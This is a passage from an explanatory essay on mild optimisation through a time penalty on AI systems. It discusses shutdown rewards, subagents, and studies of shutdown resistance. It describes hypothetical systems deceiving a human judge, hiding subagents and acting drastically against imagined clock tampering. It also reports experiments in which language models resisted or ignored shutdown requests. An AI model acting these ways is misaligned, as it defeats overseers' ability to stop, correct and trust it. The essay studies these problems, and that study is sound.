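Designers could raise λ in step with the system's speed. With λ at 0.1, the system that is ten times as fast would stop after 2.3 hours with a utility of 0.9, having done the same amount of work as the original. But the rest of the world would be no faster than before. Waiting 48 hours for paint would now deduct 4.8 from the system's total, so it would never place the order, and the higher λ would also rule out other plans that involve waiting for someone.

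Another reader of Linsefors's post objected that the system isn't mild, because it still searches for the best possible combination of plan and stopping time. Time spent planning counts towards T, but a system that compares 10,000 plans a second can compare 100,000 in ten seconds, for a penalty of about 0.00003. In the example where one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, comparing 100,000 plans makes disaster almost certain.

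Arbital calls for a decision rule with an adjustable mildness setting that a system would keep if it modified itself. Up to time T, λ has some of this stability. A system that maximises U(T) − λT has a reason to keep λ unchanged, because a successor with a different λ would probably choose plans that are worse by the system's present objective. A satisficer has no such reason to preserve its mildness. But λ controls how long the system works, not how thoroughly it searches. To limit the search as well, designers could have a quantiliser choose at random from the plans ranked best by U(T) − λT, but they would then need a safe base distribution.

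### What happens after time T

The formula assigns no value to anything after T, so it doesn't determine what the system does next. Linsefors considers a powerful optimiser with no goal dangerous in itself. Its behaviour would be hard to predict, and if the designers had accidentally left it a tiny incentive, it might pursue that incentive forever.

Uncertainty about the time makes this worse. Suppose the system planned to stop at hour 23, its clock reads 24, and it is 99.9999% sure that T has passed. Nothing it does can change its score if T has passed, but further work might still raise U if it hasn't. The system therefore chooses as if T hasn't passed, however improbable that is.

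The system will therefore act as if T were still to come and the clock were wrong, perhaps because it is faulty or someone has tampered with it. The system might then take extreme measures against the supposed tampering. As evidence builds up that T has passed, the remaining alternative explanations become stranger, and so does the system's behaviour.

Linsefors suggests adding a reward for being off, so that the system maximises

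U(T) − λT + P(the system is off at T).

The probability P can add at most 1 to the total, so a plan that lasts until T can't exceed U_max + 1 − λT. Stopping immediately gives at least U_min, even if the system fails to switch itself off. The upper limit therefore becomes

T ≤ (U_max − U_min + 1)/λ.

In the car example, the limit rises from 100 hours to 200. If the system can be certain of switching itself off immediately, it gets the extra point for doing so, and the limit falls back to 100.

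A reward for shutdown can also make a system stop too soon. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives negative rewards everywhere except in a shutdown state, where the reward is zero. That agent tries to shut down immediately. In Linsefors's formula, U gives the system a reason to finish the task first, as long as the result is worth more than the penalty for the time it takes.

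The system might also go too far in making sure that it is off, for example by wrecking a data centre to rule out a surviving copy. With λ at 0.01, raising P from 0.999 to 1 justifies up to six minutes of extra work, so the time penalty prevents the wrecking only if it would take longer than that.

### Who decides that the system is off

If we ignore subagents and assume the system has a clear boundary, "off" can mean that it produces no further output. A system could meet this definition by starting a copy of itself elsewhere and then stopping its own output. Linsefors knew of no good objective definition that would cover this case, and proposed a human judgement instead. The system counts as off if a person from the start of the task, shown the state of the world at T, would agree that the system and all its subagents and successors are off.

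Since this definition already relies on human judgement, Linsefors suggests also asking whether the world is OK, meaning not significantly worse or in greater danger than at the start. She doesn't consider this necessary for limiting optimisation, but recommends some explicit pressure against destroying the world.

The time penalty itself would still be value-neutral, but both definitions add human judgement to a formula whose main attraction was that it didn't need any. Whether a machine is running is mostly a question of fact, although the system still has to predict what a person would conclude. Judging whether the world is OK depends on values, so this safeguard could fail together with U.

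The system would also have a reason to deceive the imagined judge. One reader replied that a system on a time budget might find honesty easier than deception. If an honest shutdown takes one hour and a convincing fake takes ten, the fake incurs an extra penalty of 0.09 at λ = 0.01. But the penalty discourages deception only when deception is slower. If dismantling every subagent takes ten hours and hiding them takes one, hiding them incurs the smaller penalty.

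### Subagents and delayed harm

The time penalty covers a subagent's work up to T, as with the painter the system hired by email, but not what the subagent does afterwards. Suppose the system builds a fleet of painting robots, which finish the car in an hour. Switching the robots off would take another ten minutes and add nothing to U, so without a reward for shutdown, the system leaves them running.

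A reader of Linsefors's post raised a more deliberate version of the problem. Utility functions tend to give a system too much incentive to control the future, so its best policy might be to create a powerful subagent and switch itself off almost immediately. That incentive depends on what U measures. If U at time T reflects how likely the car is to stay pink for the next century, the system gains by leaving behind a robot that will guard the car regardless of the consequences. If U reflects only whether the car is pink at T, the system gains nothing from having the car guarded after that.

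The same reader proposed rewarding only past achievements, with no further reward after T. For example, the system could earn a point for having painted a car by T, but nothing for improving the car's prospects. This removes the incentive to arrange the future but gives the system no reason to clear up after itself, so the painting robots would still be running.

A system can also cause harm after time T without building a subagent. Another reader imagined a system that alters physics data, which later leads people to run a catastrophic experiment they believe is safe. At time T, the world looks normal and every machine is off, and even a person who examined it carefully might approve it. On this view, building a subagent is just one way for a system to have unwanted influence over the future.

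Designers could wait a year before judging the result, but if the penalty covers the whole year, it comes to 87.6 at λ = 0.01, so no car is worth painting. If the penalty stops sooner, helpers can again work without adding to it. An impact penalty that extends beyond T could cover some delayed effects, but deciding which effects should count is difficult.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

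People may also want to stop a system before the time it has chosen. If people switch off the system in the earlier example after ten hours, its utility is 0.63 and its total is 0.53. If it continues to hour 23, its total is 0.67, so it gains 0.14 by avoiding the early shutdown. Linsefors's reward for being off doesn't change this, because the system receives it in either case.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how current models respond to such interruptions. They inserted shutdown requests at ten points in records of agents at work, using 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work. Across seven models and six kinds of request, the highest resistance rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. No model complied every time. Some agents continued even after verifying that the request was authorised, explaining that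 they were prioritising unfinished work.

Unclear instructions may account for some resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solving maths problems learned partway through that requesting another would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, none resisted.

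Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes removing an agent's motive to resist shutdown. His agents would prefer one course of events to another only when both last the same amount of time. They would prefer painting two cars in ten hours to painting one car in ten hours, but would have no preference between a ten-hour run and a twenty-hour run, so they would gain nothing by postponing shutdown.

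Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train such agents by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose runs of the same length. They measured two properties. The first, neutrality, is

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. The second property, usefulness, compares what the agent achieves in a run with the best possible result for a run of that length. Simple agents that collected coins in small grids learned to be both neutral and useful.

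Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. They also gave four language models a new kind of test, in which a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. According to the team's post, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the training reduced the share of answers that influenced shutdown in all four models, by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with training on an ordinary reward. The reduction was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown offered little benefit. This is encouraging because the test differed from the training, but choosing an answer in a test is much easier to study than resisting shutdown during real work.

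Thorstad objects that indifference to length makes agents less productive. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one. A neutral agent collects 1.5 on average, yet still gets the maximum score for usefulness because it does as well as possible at each length. If the long run offered 100 coins, the agent would average 50.5. Thorstad points out that the loss can be arbitrarily large, and argues that the case for accepting that loss depends on unproven assumptions about how dangerous resistance would be. With two lengths, though, a neutral agent always gets at least half of what the long run offers.

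Thornley's approach doesn't combine easily with a time penalty, because a penalty on the length of a run is a preference between lengths. Two runs of the same length receive equal penalties, so λ would have no effect on an agent that compares only such runs. Designers might avoid this problem by separating the time when the agent finishes its task from the time when people switch it off. The agent could then prefer to finish sooner within a run of any given length, without preferring a shorter or longer run. This would still leave a powerful system idle between finishing and shutdown.

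### Choosing λ for an unfamiliar task

Hours are easier to think about than units of impact. If U runs from 0 to 1, designers who want a system to work for no more than a day can set λ to 1/24, or about 0.042 per hour, even when the task is unfamiliar. But this doesn't guarantee that the system will do anything useful. In the earlier example, it would stop after about nine hours with a utility of 0.58, and it wouldn't start at all if it needed paint that took 48 hours to arrive.

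Under a time penalty, it is dangerous to begin with a high λ and gradually lower it, as designers often do with an impact penalty, because a fast, destructive plan can become worthwhile before a slow, careful one. With the careful 48-hour plan and the destructive two-hour plan, the system does nothing while λ is above 0.49. Once λ falls below that, the destructive plan beats doing nothing. The careful plan doesn't beat doing nothing until λ falls below 0.021, and doesn't beat the destructive plan until λ falls below about 0.0004.

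Starting with a low λ avoids this trap, but it allows the excessively long effort the penalty was meant to prevent. Adjusting λ while the system runs could also go wrong. Overman and Bayati's controller raises λ after harmful actions. If haste caused the harm, a higher λ on time would encourage more haste, and the controller would keep raising λ until the system stopped working.

Developers of language models have found workable settings for a related penalty, on the length of a model's reasoning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a mild discount produced shorter answers to maths problems, with about the same accuracy as training without a discount. Too strong a discount favoured short answers even when they were less likely to be correct. The researchers tried several strengths, kept those that produced models at least as accurate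 in training as one with no discount, and picked the strength that gave the shortest answers.

This works for maths because a program can check the answers. The same procedure could find a λ that preserves the *measured* quality of a car's paintwork, but it wouldn't detect a skipped safety check that the measure left out. Designers could instead look at how long careful people take to do similar jobs, and exempt that much time from the penalty. Those times would reflect how much time people think safety is worth, so the setting would depend on human values even though measuring time doesn't.
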